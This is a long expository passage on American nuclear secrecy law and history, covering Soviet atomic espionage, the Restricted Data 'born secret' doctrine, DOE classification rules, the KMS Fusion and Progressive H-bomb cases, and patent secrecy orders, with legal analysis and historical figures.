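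Fuchs's information on the hydrogen bomb was much less useful. In 1948 he passed on an account of American thinking from two years earlier. Unlike the 1945 design, it described something nobody had built. The Soviet leadership responded by setting up two groups, one that received the intelligence and another, which included the physicist Andrei Sakharov, that did not. The first Soviet thermonuclear device, tested in 1953, used Sakharov's idea. Khariton said the American material had been "all wrong".

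### The uranium shortage

Even with a bomb design, the Soviet Union lacked uranium. The Manhattan Project had used ore from the Belgian Congo, and Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. Soviet officials had barely begun prospecting. They knew of undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and a mine in Czechoslovakia that was too small.

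A Soviet mission to Germany in 1945 found about 100 tons of uranium oxide. Kurchatov thought this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. American troops had already removed another 1,000 tons from territory about to come under Soviet control. In 1946 the Soviet Union found large uranium deposits in its zone of Germany, and it then got most of the ore for its early programme from eastern Europe.

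By 1951 the Soviet programme involved more than 600,000 people, over four times the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. About half of them were mining or prospecting for uranium, including some 200,000 in eastern Europe. Espionage could not replace that labour or prevent production problems. A breakdown in plutonium production closed the first production reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov had aimed for a bomb in 1947.

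### How much time the theft saved

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union range from about one year to three. The Department of Energy says that it probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months, citing Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* and a later history by Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin, who used KGB records. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that the Soviet Union had enough good physicists to build a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly. Khariton told Higgins that espionage saved two or three years.

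Khariton's figure deserves some weight because exaggerating the spies' contribution would have run against his professional interest. In the 1990s former KGB officers were claiming that spies had created the Soviet bomb, and Khariton and Smirnov defended the physicists' role in *The Khariton version*. But Khariton was 89 when he spoke to Higgins, and was recalling decisions made more than forty years before.

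American forecasts are a rough guide to how much time espionage may have saved the Soviet Union. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, physicists writing in 1946 expected a Soviet bomb in about five years, or 1951, two years after the actual test. The National Security Archive describes an official intelligence paper, issued three days before President Truman announced the test, that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Espionage can't account for all of that four-year error, because analysts could also have misjudged Soviet industry, the supply of ore, or how much Stalin would spend.

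The uranium shortage makes the lower estimates of time saved more plausible for the weapon design alone, because finishing the design early saves no time if the plutonium is not ready. But the spies also helped with production, which was slower. Fuchs knew about enrichment as well as weapons, and the Soviet project could use methods that the Americans had already shown to work. Since nobody knows how many failed attempts this prevented, a saving of one to two years seems reasonable, with Khariton's three years as an upper figure.

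### Which spies saw the whole bomb

Compartmentalization gave the two Army technicians, Seborer and Greenglass, less access than the scientific staff had. Seborer worked on firing circuits and test measurements. In January 2020 the *New York Times* suggested that he had known more than the other three Los Alamos spies, but Carr rejects this. Seborer would have known nothing about producing uranium or plutonium and little about weapons physics. Carr judges his information about as valuable as that of Greenglass, who knew about parts from a different workshop.

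No record shows what Seborer took, so this argument is about what he could have seen. Los Alamos rules allowed safes to stay open while an authorized person watched them, so a determined thief might have taken material from outside his own job. In 1964 the Soviet Union awarded Seborer the Order of the Red Star, which suggests that his spying had some value.

The barriers also protected detailed records better than ideas. In 1956 the FBI asked whether Seborer could have figured out how the bomb worked. Ralph Carlisle Smith, who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, replied that someone with even limited knowledge of nuclear physics could have deduced the bomb's basic principle from information in Seborer's division. Getting the design files of other divisions would have been far harder.

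The same rules did little to limit what Fuchs learned. As a member of the scientific staff, he attended meetings that brought the divisions together, and he had at least some knowledge of every major part of the laboratory's work. He also wrote many of its technical reports. A stricter system might have kept some of this from him, but the theorists had to combine results from several groups to do their jobs. Cairncross and Norwood were not scientists, but they had similar access because important papers passed through their employers' offices.

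Dividing the work could not stop Soviet intelligence from combining what its spies reported. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were at Los Alamos at the same time, and none knew that the others were spying, so Moscow had separate accounts to compare. Even a fragment was useful to Soviet managers who feared an American deception if it agreed with what Fuchs had sent.

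## Restricted Data: secret by law from the moment of creation, 1946 to today

When the war ended, the Army still controlled the bomb programme and its secrets, and Congress had to decide who should take over. On 20 December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that divided nuclear knowledge into two categories. It would have let scientists publish "basic scientific information" freely and let the government restrict "related technical information".

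According to Quist, basic science proved hard to separate from its applications. For example, Fermi's withheld graphite measurement was basic science with a direct use in reactor design. The final Act dropped the distinction and controlled almost all information of both kinds.

Congress also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 would protect atomic information adequately. Those doubts grew in early 1946, when news of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States strengthened the case for tight control. The news had little to do with publication by outsiders, however. Nunn May, the physicist whom Gouzenko's documents had exposed, had authorized access to the information he passed on.

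Congress concluded that atomic weapons, power and science were largely inseparable. The Atomic Energy Act became law on 1 August 1946 and transferred the atomic programme to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Quist considers the Act's controls on information stricter than any Congress has imposed before or since. He quotes two commentators who compared the Act to a tribe guarding an image of its war god. The image's attendants may never look at the whole of it or speak of what they have seen.

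### The definition in 1946 and 1954

In 1946, Congress defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning" how to make or use atomic weapons, how to produce fissionable material, or how to generate power from it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, still in force with amendments, replaced the 1946 law and changed the definition only slightly.

| | Act of 1946 | Act of 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Manufacture or utilization | Design, manufacture or utilization |
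| Material | Production of "fissionable material" | Production of "special nuclear material" |
| Energy | Use of the material to produce "power" | Use of the material to produce "energy" |
| Test for declassification | Publication would not adversely affect the common defense and security | Publication would pose no "undue risk" to the common defense and security |
| Reasons to share information | Scientific progress | Scientific and industrial progress, public understanding |

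Both definitions depend on subject matter alone and, unlike the executive order, do not require an official to identify any damage from disclosure.

The 1954 Act made more difference to what the Commission could release. American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower had proposed in December 1953 to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries. The old test for declassification allowed no adverse effect. The new test, "undue risk", let officials accept some risk in return for a benefit. Congress also told the Commission to review its secrets continuously.

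### How information becomes secret

Information that fits the definition is secret at once, without anyone having to mark it or decide that it is secret. Quist explains that under the Act the government has no power to make information Restricted Data. It can only declassify the information or, since 1954, move it to another category. The reasoning was that a new discovery might be so important to national security that it had to be controlled immediately. The Act never calls Restricted Data "classified", but implies that it is by providing for its declassification.

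The restrictions also apply regardless of who owns the information. A private person may lawfully create Restricted Data, but may not communicate it to anyone who lacks authorization. Quist notes that the person who created it could even lose the right to keep the work for lacking a clearance or a need to know.

In practice someone still has to judge whether a new result fits the definition. The Department of Energy, which inherited this job in 1977, sets out the procedure in Part 1045 of its regulations, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*. New information that fits the definition is presumed classified until the director of the department's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination". The director considers, among other things:

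- whether knowledgeable observers already know the information or could easily see it;
- whether it would significantly help an adversary or a terrorist group to develop a nuclear weapon;
- whether publication would harm foreign relations;
- whether publication would benefit public discussion or economic growth.

The director can classify the information only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk, and must leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt. The statutory definition has no such test of harm. Quist questioned an earlier version of the doubt rule, from 1998, because he was not sure the Act gave officials that discretion. On his reading, an official cannot choose whether information is Restricted Data, but can find that it is and then immediately declassify it, which may have the same result for an author.

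The regulations also presume that detailed weapon designs, the weapons' vulnerabilities and the details of critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data. They presume that basic science, including mathematics and theoretical physics, and information about civilian power reactors, apart from uranium enrichment technology, are unclassified. The regulations therefore revive McMahon's failed distinction in a weaker form, as a presumption that officials can override in a particular case.

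Unlike information classified under the executive order, Restricted Data has no expiry date. A leak doesn't declassify it, and people with access must not confirm whether published information is secret or accurate. Officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection's selection or completeness adds enough value.

### Formerly Restricted Data and the 2011 request

Soldiers who store, move or plan the use of nuclear weapons need some information about them. The 1954 Act therefore allowed the Commission and the Department of Defense to remove information from Restricted Data if it related primarily to the military use of weapons and the ordinary safeguards for defence information were adequate to protect it. This information, called Formerly Restricted Data, is still classified. Military personnel can see it with their military clearances, but the government must still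 treat it as Restricted Data when sharing it abroad.

Information about other countries' nuclear programmes can also be Restricted Data, wherever it originated. The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence can jointly move it into a separate category, Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information, so that intelligence agencies can use it more easily. Transclassification means moving information between categories without declassifying it.

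For decades these transfers were irreversible. On 4 August 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress to change this, because some weapon design information had moved into Formerly Restricted Data and he believed it was inadequately protected. Andrew Weston-Dawkes of the department's classification office had said in 2010 that the category held some of the most sensitive design information, including how weapons are armed and how the military prevents their unauthorized use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"*.

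Congress agreed. Section 3163 of the defence authorization act for 2013, whose text appears in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 4310* (2012), allows the Energy and Defense departments to return design information to the Restricted Data category. To do so, they must jointly determine that the original reason for moving the information has ended or diminished, that this category is more appropriate, and that the change serves national security. A parallel provision covers foreign nuclear information. The act became law on 2 January 2013.

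None of this information had been public, so the change did not reduce public access. *Congress Permits Reclassification of Restricted Data*, also from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that outsiders could not detect such a transfer. It suggests that removing the most sensitive designs might make it easier to declassify the rest, much of which concerns old storage sites and stockpiles.

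Quist reports that officials once understood the Act to forbid reclassifying information that the government had already declassified. The current regulations allow the director to classify new information in a declassified subject area, unless it has already spread widely in the open literature.

### Offences and their intent requirements

The criminal penalties are narrower than the secrecy rule. The U.S. Code makes it a crime for anyone to communicate Restricted Data in some circumstances, which depend largely on what the person intends or has reason to believe.

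| Offence | Who can commit it | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating the data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Life in prison, or a shorter term and a $100,000 fine |
| Communicating the data | Anyone | Reason to believe someone will use it to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Ten years and a $50,000 fine |
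| Acquiring the data | Anyone | The same intent to injure or to secure an advantage | Life in prison, or a shorter term and a $100,000 fine |
| Tampering with documents or equipment used in certain nuclear work | Anyone | The same intent to injure or to secure an advantage | Life in prison, or a shorter term and a $20,000 fine |
| Disclosing the data to an unauthorized person | Present and former government staff, service members, contractors, licensees and their employees | Knowing disclosure, with at least reason to believe that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorized | $12,500 fine |

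Until 1969, the most serious of these crimes could carry the death penalty. Prosecutors now have ten years to bring charges for communicating, acquiring or tampering with Restricted Data. They needed the express direction of the Attorney General until Congress removed that safeguard in 1990.

An employee who carelessly tells a friend about classified work can commit the disclosure offence without meaning harm, but a private author with no government connection generally cannot commit it alone. Prosecutors would have to show at least that the author had reason to believe someone would use the data against the United States or to another country's advantage. Proving this could be difficult if the author wanted to inform a public debate, although a court might find that anyone publishing a detailed weapon design had reason to expect misuse.

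### Injunctions and patents

The government can also try to stop a disclosure before it happens. Under the U.S. Code, if the responsible agency believes that someone is about to violate the Act or a regulation under it, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction, with or without a criminal prosecution. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 25.37 Violations* provides for injunctions under the Atomic Energy Act, but for other classified information it relies instead on the sanctions in the executive order. An injunction against publication is a prior restraint. The government's one attempt to enforce such an order against a magazine, in 1979, ended without a final ruling.

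Patents posed a further problem, because an inventor normally receives a patent in return for publishing how the invention works. Congress barred patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons and revoked existing ones, with "just compensation" for their owners under the U.S. Code. Inventions with other nuclear uses can still receive patents. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2181*, an inventor who learns that an invention is useful for producing or using nuclear material must report it to the government within 180 days, unless they apply for a patent in that time. If they do apply, the Patent Office must show the application to the responsible agency. Inventors can also apply for compensation, royalties or awards under the U.S. Code.

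### What a private author must do now

The Department of Energy first codified its rules on Restricted Data in 1998, and the present version dates from its *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). It applies to any person, including a company or university, who generates information that might be Restricted Data. Anyone who plans to release such information publicly must first have it reviewed by the Office of Classification or an official authorized by the department.

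Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but does not have to reveal what the information is. The Secretary first used this power on 26 June 2001, for private work on enriching uranium with lasers.

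The Act and the regulations seem to differ on when private work becomes secret. Under the Act, a private calculation that fits the definition is secret immediately. Under the regulations, it apparently becomes classified only when the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs a document. However, the regulations also presume that new information within the definition is classified until officials have reviewed it, with no exception for private work, so a cautious author would treat the work as secret during the review. The signature requirement still prevents a junior official from permanently classifying a private citizen's research.

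Authors can also struggle to know when to ask for a review, because the published presumptions are general and the department restricts its detailed classification guides to people who need them. Ignoring the review requirement may be grounds for administrative sanctions, such as a reprimand or dismissal, but these would have little effect on a student or anyone else without a government job, for whom an injunction would be the more realistic threat.

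The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have made Part 1045 expire after five years unless the department extended it. The department withdrew that rule on 9 July after objections, but an identical proposal was still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). Part 1045 remained in force in a later copy of the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Management of Restricted Data*. If it lapsed, the Act's definition and penalties would survive, but private authors would lose the requirement for a signature from the top of the department.

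### Permits, clearances and Sigma categories

Before 1954 the government gave private companies very little access to Restricted Data for commercial purposes. The Commission began admitting companies to study groups in 1951 and had approved 18 groups by December 1954. The 1954 Act encouraged a nuclear industry but did not expressly provide a way for companies to see the secrets they needed. On 20 April 1955 the Commission created access permits, which allowed holders to use Restricted Data on civil nuclear energy in their own business. Any new Restricted Data a permit holder produced fell under the same controls.

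Individuals also needed clearances. The Commission kept its full Q clearance, which covered any classified data, and added an L clearance for atomic information at the lowest level, Confidential. Today a Q clearance can give access to Restricted Data up to Top Secret. An L clearance covers Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, although its holder may see other classified information up to Secret.

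The wartime need-to-know rule still applies, and part of it is now in the statute. Under the U.S. Code, members of the armed forces and Defense Department employees can receive Restricted Data only after the head of their agency certifies that their duties require it. Everyone must also complete training on how to recognize, mark and submit potentially restricted material.

The Energy Department further divides its most sensitive weapons data into numbered Sigma categories, and a person with a Q clearance needs separate approval for each one. Under a scheme adopted in 2011, Sigma 15 covers the systems that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, and Sigma 14 covers ways of defeating them. Sigma 18 covers designs that would help another country build a weapon based on an American one, and Sigma 20 covers improvised nuclear devices. The categories continue the Manhattan Project's compartmentalization,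 but they divide information by how someone could misuse it as well as by who does the work.

### One page of calculations, three authors

Suppose a weapons laboratory employee, a company using its own money and a student independently write the same page of new calculations detailing a critical step in uranium enrichment. The Act and the executive order treat these cases very differently.

| Author | Atomic Energy Act | Executive-order classification |
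|---|---|---|
| Laboratory employee | Presumed Restricted Data from the start | Eligible, but secret only once an official classifies it |
| Company | Within the definition from the start, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can formally classify it | Outside the order unless the government owns or controls the page |
| Student | The same as the company | Outside the order |

The employee's page would go to a trained classifier at the laboratory. If no existing guide covered the page, the Office of Classification would decide, normally within 90 days of receiving it, and the laboratory would have to protect it as at least Secret until then. If the employee knowingly gave the page to an unauthorized person, prosecutors could seek the $12,500 fine without proving intent to harm the country.

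The company would have to submit the page before publishing it, and might be unable to sell research it had paid for. If it were also a government contractor or licensee, the disclosure offence could apply to it and its employees. Under the executive order alone, the company could publish the page unless a contract or another law prevented it.

The student would have the same duty to seek a review but would probably be the least likely to know about it. Posting the page online would not be a crime just because it contained Restricted Data. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the student intended someone to misuse it or had reason to believe someone would. If officials learned of the plan in time, they could ask a court to stop it, and the Secretary's signature could leave the student with no right to show anyone the work.

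## Private companies, writers and inventors under secrecy law, 1954 to 1981

The Atomic Energy Commission assumed from the start that private research could produce Restricted Data, but for years it avoided having to prove this. Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, traced the question through the Commission's records in a study for *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980). In 1947 the Attorney General told the Commission that Congress had probably meant to cover private work. He suggested removing any doubt by adding words such as "whatever the source or origin" to the law. The Commission passed his letter to its oversight committee in Congress, which did nothing.

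During the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission did not need to decide whether secrecy law bound companies that had not agreed to it. Companies wanted the Commission's reactor data and accepted its secrecy rules in contracts or access permits, so any Restricted Data they created was covered by an agreement they had signed.

Critics still wanted Congress to narrow the law. In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for New York City's bar association, proposed that atomic information be "born free", except for weapons data and anything else the Commission specifically found harmful to publish. An expert panel recommended in 1956 that only weapons information be secret from its creation. The Commission objected that the armed forces would then decide which reactor research to classify, a decision the Act had given to a civilian agency. Congress did not change the definition of Restricted Data.

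### Private gas centrifuges

In 1960 several American companies became interested in the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Commission was reluctant to turn them away. Private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, and the US government wanted American industry to lead the world market in nuclear technology. But centrifuges might let a country make weapons material cheaply in small, easily hidden plants.

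The Commission first planned to give a company its centrifuge data if the company agreed to obey the secrecy rules, hand over all the technical data it produced and license its inventions to the government. The company would still own the inventions and collect royalties on the government's use of them. However, the Commission's staff pointed out that a company that did not want the data would have no obligations to the Commission.

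In November 1960 the staff proposed applying the same terms to every centrifuge permit, whether or not the company wanted government data. Several companies asked why their work had to be classified and why the Commission should have rights to it. The final rule, which took effect on 20 April 1961, kept these terms. It implied that private centrifuge research would inevitably produce Restricted Data.

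By autumn 1963 the staff doubted that this was enough. Some companies were developing equipment that was meant for non-nuclear purposes but could also help produce weapons material, and many of their engineers had worked on classified projects. The staff drafted a new regulation, Part 26, which would require a permit to share privately created Restricted Data. In the July 1964 draft, they stated openly that the legal definition covered the work of people who had never taken part in a government atomic programme.

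The staff also proposed to stop giving companies the Commission's centrifuge data, because the Commission's own contractors were far ahead of private industry. Companies could have continued their research, but under tighter control and without the data that had made a permit worth having. Hewlett does not say which companies built centrifuges or how much money they lost. He writes that the staff rejected a complete ban on sharing private centrifuge data because it would have raised too plainly the question of whether the government was taking property without compensation.

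### The defeat of Part 26

In March 1965 the commissioners approved the draft on condition that the staff consult the Justice Department. Wayne Barrett, a lawyer there, doubted that the Act gave the Commission this power. He thought that if Congress had meant to take such a drastic step, it would have said so. He then went through the sections on which the Commission relied:

- The section telling the Commission to control Restricted Data stated a policy and granted no power.
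- The clearance requirements applied to contractors and licensees, which implied that the Commission had no control over anyone else.
- One power to make regulations covered only data that a person had "received" through an activity authorized under the Act.
- The criminal penalties were aimed at treasonable conduct and conspiracy.

Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer, admitted that these arguments had "substantial merit", but replied that the sections had to be read together, in light of the public's fear in 1945 of losing the secret of the bomb. He also relied on a more general power to make regulations, which carried no criminal penalties. Justice Department officials eventually accepted the draft, provided that the Commission removed the draft's specific references to criminal sanctions.

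The Commission published the proposal in 1967. The New York City bar association called the definition "fragile support" for such a large restriction on private people, and argued that the rule violated constitutional protections of free speech and due process. The American Civil Liberties Union called it a prior restraint. Parks and his colleagues tried to make the rule less vague by defining its subjects more narrowly, but other staff complained that this left loopholes. The commissioners sent the legal questions to outside experts again in January 1969 and never issued the rule.

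The Commission continued to claim the authority anyway. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Commission published a notice in 1972 instructing "any person" working on isotope separation, which includes uranium enrichment, to report when a process had been shown to work.

### KMS Fusion

Late in 1969, KMS Industries of Michigan consulted the Commission about laser fusion, in which powerful lasers compress and heat a small pellet of fuel until its atoms join and release energy. Some of the physics was relevant to hydrogen bombs, so the Commission considered the company's research secret from the start.

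The idea came from Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, who had worked at Los Alamos. Scienceline, drawing on Wellerstein, reports that the Commission asked Brueckner to attend a Soviet fusion conference in 1968 but showed no interest in the ideas he brought back. After the Defense Department paid for some theoretical studies, he turned to Keeve Siegel, the physicist who ran KMS. Brueckner recalled in an oral history for the American Institute of Physics that he went to the Commission's director of classification himself once Siegel realized what the research was showing.

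Without Part 26, the Commission went back to negotiating no-cost contracts, as it had in the 1950s. The government paid nothing under such a contract, but a company that signed one gave the government a legal basis for controlling the information. KMS gained approval to continue with its own money.

The company had more trouble with its patents. Brueckner applied for one on fuel pellets in July 1970, and the Commission treated the application as Restricted Data. That October the Patent Office issued a secrecy order, which forbade him to disclose the invention, and it lifted the order four years later. A patent examiner then rejected the application on the ground that the invention was useful only in an atomic weapon. The Department of Energy supported Brueckner, and in June 1980, almost ten years after he applied, an appeals court overturned the rejection because the pellets had other uses.

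KMS's experiments went faster. The company formed a subsidiary, KMS Fusion, in 1971. On 1 May 1974 it produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, according to *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO. Time reported that the company called its result a "definitive step" towards controlling fusion. Soon afterwards KMS began sending the Commission proposals, and in 1976 and 1977 it received government contracts to conduct laser experiments and make fuel targets. GAO found that it had fully complied with both contracts.

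Some details of the case are uncertain. Bryan Siebert, a former head of the Energy Department's classification office, told FAS he remembered officials treating some of KMS's technology as classified, but he called Wikipedia's account "inaccurate in many ways". Secrecy around laser fusion outlasted the company's dispute with the Commission. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reports that the Energy Department decided only in December 1993 to declassify parts of Livermore's work.

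KMS is an imperfect test of whether the government can classify purely private research, because its leading scientist had done classified work for the government and reported the idea himself. KMS and the centrifuge companies also wanted data, permission or contracts, which gave them reason to cooperate. An AI developer that needed none of these would have less reason to cooperate.

### Students with public sources

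In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, wrote a paper on how to design an atomic bomb, using only public information. He had no plutonium, and he wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on it. "If I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could," he said. Zhang and Henderson report in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified the paper and made it illegal to distribute.

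Two years later Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard student, found a weapons document in the public library at Los Alamos and wrote a paper about it. The Energy Department classified the paper. Rotow returned the next year to research for the American Civil Liberties Union what weapons information was publicly available, and he copied another report, which officials had declassified by mistake. His case shows that an outsider could find real secrets through the government's errors.

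### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb article

The most important test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had researched the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, using published material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. His article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", described how the weapon works. The magazine said it wanted to show that official secrecy gave the public a false sense of security.

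On 27 February the Energy Department received a copy to check for technical accuracy. Its reviewers decided that parts of the article were Restricted Data. Officials offered to cut and rewrite those parts so that the magazine could publish the rest, but the editors refused. On 9 March the Justice Department obtained a temporary court order against publication.

The government argued that Morland had created Restricted Data by combining facts that nobody had published together. It did not claim that he had stolen documents or had access to classified information. It conceded that some of the facts were already public in scattered places, but said most of the restricted material was not available in this form. It also argued that the article was secret from the moment he wrote it, even if it was entirely his own work.

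The government had to overcome a 1971 Supreme Court ruling that allowed newspapers to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that the government would have had to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. Justice White noted that Congress had passed no law specifically authorizing a ban on publication. In 1979, however, the government could point to the Atomic Energy Act, which set criminal penalties and provided for injunctions.

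*The Progressive* answered that the Act did not expressly mention publication. It also argued that the law was too broad, since it restricted information regardless of where it came from or how widely available it was, and too vague, since ordinary citizens could not tell what officials had declassified. The magazine cited a 1945 appeals court decision about a man named Heine, who had sent Germany reports on American aircraft production compiled from magazines, trade literature, conversations and other lawful sources. The case was a close precedent because Heine's reports, like the magazine's article, were a new collection of public facts.

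### Judge Warren's ruling

Judge Robert Warren held a closed hearing and, on 26 March, issued a preliminary injunction that banned publication while the case continued. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists.

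Judge Warren rejected the argument about public sources. After reading the secret evidence, he concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the weapon that he could not find in public sources. He added that even if some of the facts were public, Morland had needed skill to recognize and combine the relevant ones. He found the statute neither vague nor overbroad, and saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

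On the constitutional question, Warren relied on *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on a newspaper but suggested that the government could stop the press from revealing troop movements in wartime. He compared the article to such a report and decided that the right to life outweighed the right to publish.

The comparison is weak on timing. An enemy can attack a troopship within days of learning when it sails, whereas a country that read Morland's article would have needed years, a working atomic bomb and a large industry to use it. The possible harm was far greater than the loss of a ship, but it is hard to call it immediate. The press lawyer Floyd Abrams told the House committee that the government should have to prove direct and immediate harm, not merely that the material was restricted.

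Under the ruling, the intent requirement also did little to limit the law. Zhang and Henderson observe that Warren appeared to infer the magazine's "reason to believe" from the fact that the information could be harmful. On that reading, prosecutors would hardly need to examine what an author thought.

### The scientists' affidavits

Much of the technical argument took place in sworn statements that the public could not read, but two of the government's statements were public. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown swore that the article correctly described, in general, the basic principles of a thermonuclear weapon. Jack Rosengren, a weapons consultant to the Energy Department, swore that it went far beyond any other publication in identifying the design used in American weapons.

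These statements helped the government show that the article was dangerous, but any foreign government could also learn from them that Morland was right. Department rules forbade weapons experts to confirm or deny the accuracy of such articles. Physicists at the Livermore and Argonne laboratories complained that the affidavits had revealed classified information. The department replied that it had reviewed Rosengren's statement with the Justice Department and found it unclassified.

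Hugh DeWitt, a Livermore physicist who disagreed with the government's position, wrote three affidavits for the court. Livermore later investigated him for allegedly mishandling classified information in one of them. Four Argonne scientists wrote to Senator John Glenn in April 1979 asking for an investigation of the government's disclosures. The department classified their letter and kept it classified even after national publications had printed it in full. It declassified the letter on 19 March 1980, the day before a House hearing on the case.

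### Collapse and settlement

The magazine asked the courts for a quick appeal. The Supreme Court refused in July, partly because the magazine had been slow to file its papers. The appeals court heard arguments on 13 September, but by then the secret was getting out.

On 27 August Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, sent an 18-page letter to three members of Congress and several newspapers. The letter contained substantially the same restricted information as Morland's article. Hansen believed the government had let its own scientists publish the basic ideas and was now holding private citizens to a stricter standard. On 15 September the Justice Department obtained an order stopping *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, from publishing the letter. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which was not among the letter's known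 recipients, printed it in full. The government dropped both cases on 17 September.

The injunction against *The Progressive* lasted less than six months. It failed because the government had to identify each person who held the information and get an order before they published. The lawsuit also drew attention to the subject and confirmed that the article was worth reading.

A final settlement followed on 4 September 1980. The court released about 95 percent of the secret case file and kept the rest restricted for five years. The government agreed not to prosecute anyone. The magazine had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000, and Warren refused to remove his orders from the record.

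Because no higher court reviewed the injunction and no trial took place, the case left several questions open:

- whether the Constitution allows the government to ban publication of Restricted Data that a private person created;
- whether the Act authorizes a ban on publication, since it mentions only communicating, transmitting and disclosing;
- whether a new combination of public facts can be Restricted Data;
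- whether a private author could be convicted of a crime for publishing one.

Warren sided with the government on the first three, but this was a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge, and he never directly discussed the idea that information could be secret from birth.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The government also controlled private ideas through patent law, and did so far more often. In 1917, during the First World War, Congress first allowed the Patent Office to keep inventions secret, and it made the power more lasting in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. When an application looks sensitive, the Patent Office shows it to the defence agencies. If an agency head considers that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent.

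| | Restricted Data in 1980 | Secrecy order in 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes private work secret | Its subject | An agency's request, after the inventor applies for a patent |
| How long it lasts | Until the government declassifies it | One year, but the agency can renew it |
| Compensation | For some patent rights, but not for classification itself | For damage from the order and for government use |
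| Maximum penalty for disclosure | Life in prison, depending on intent | Two years in prison and a $10,000 fine |

The one-year limit had little effect at first. Orders remained in force without review during a national emergency, and the emergency President Truman declared in December 1950 did not legally end for this purpose until March 1979. The number of orders rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958. It stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for the next two decades, then fell to about 3,500 by 1980.

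Most of these orders did not restrict independent inventors. For example, the Energy Department renewed 1,117 orders in 1979, only 76 of which covered privately owned applications. The rest covered inventions from the department's own programmes or from foreign governments. Orders on private applications lasted 11 years on average.

Inventors could seek compensation, but few did. The armed services' patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders over 40 years, while the Defense Department had received 29 administrative claims since 1945. The department had denied ten claims and settled eight, five only after the inventor sued. One inventor had obtained a special act of Congress, and the other ten claims were still pending, half of them in court.

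The largest settlements went to big companies. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961 for a radar invention, plus future licence payments. General Electric received $400,000 in 1977, and another $875,000 for a licence. Both settlements also covered the government's use of the patents, so the amounts do not measure the cost of secrecy alone. An inventor whose only possible customer was the government had a weaker claim, because the defence agencies argued that an order caused no damage if the government never used the invention.

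No court had ever reviewed whether a particular secrecy order was justified. The House Committee on Government Operations concluded that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real" and that Congress had never explained why the country needed invention secrecy in peacetime.

An inventor could usually avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent, but then had no protection against people who copied the invention. Nuclear inventors did not have this choice, because the Atomic Energy Act required them to report certain inventions even if they never sought a patent.

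### The dispute over cryptography, 1978 to 1981

Cryptography had no equivalent of Restricted Data. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had long dominated the field, but university researchers were beginning to publish their own work. In April 1977 two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation, which funded some of this research, that a presidential directive gave their agency "control" over cryptographic work. The foundation's staff had already checked and found that no such directive covered research. One of the NSA officials said they would have to get a law passed.

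In April 1978 the NSA used the Invention Secrecy Act to have the Patent Office place a secrecy order on an invention by Professor George Davida, whose research had support from the foundation. It was one of two widely publicized NSA orders that year, and the agency later withdrew it. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, told the House committee that the law was sound but that the government had applied it with too little care. He now required a board of senior employees to agree before the agency requested an order. By 1980 the NSA had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

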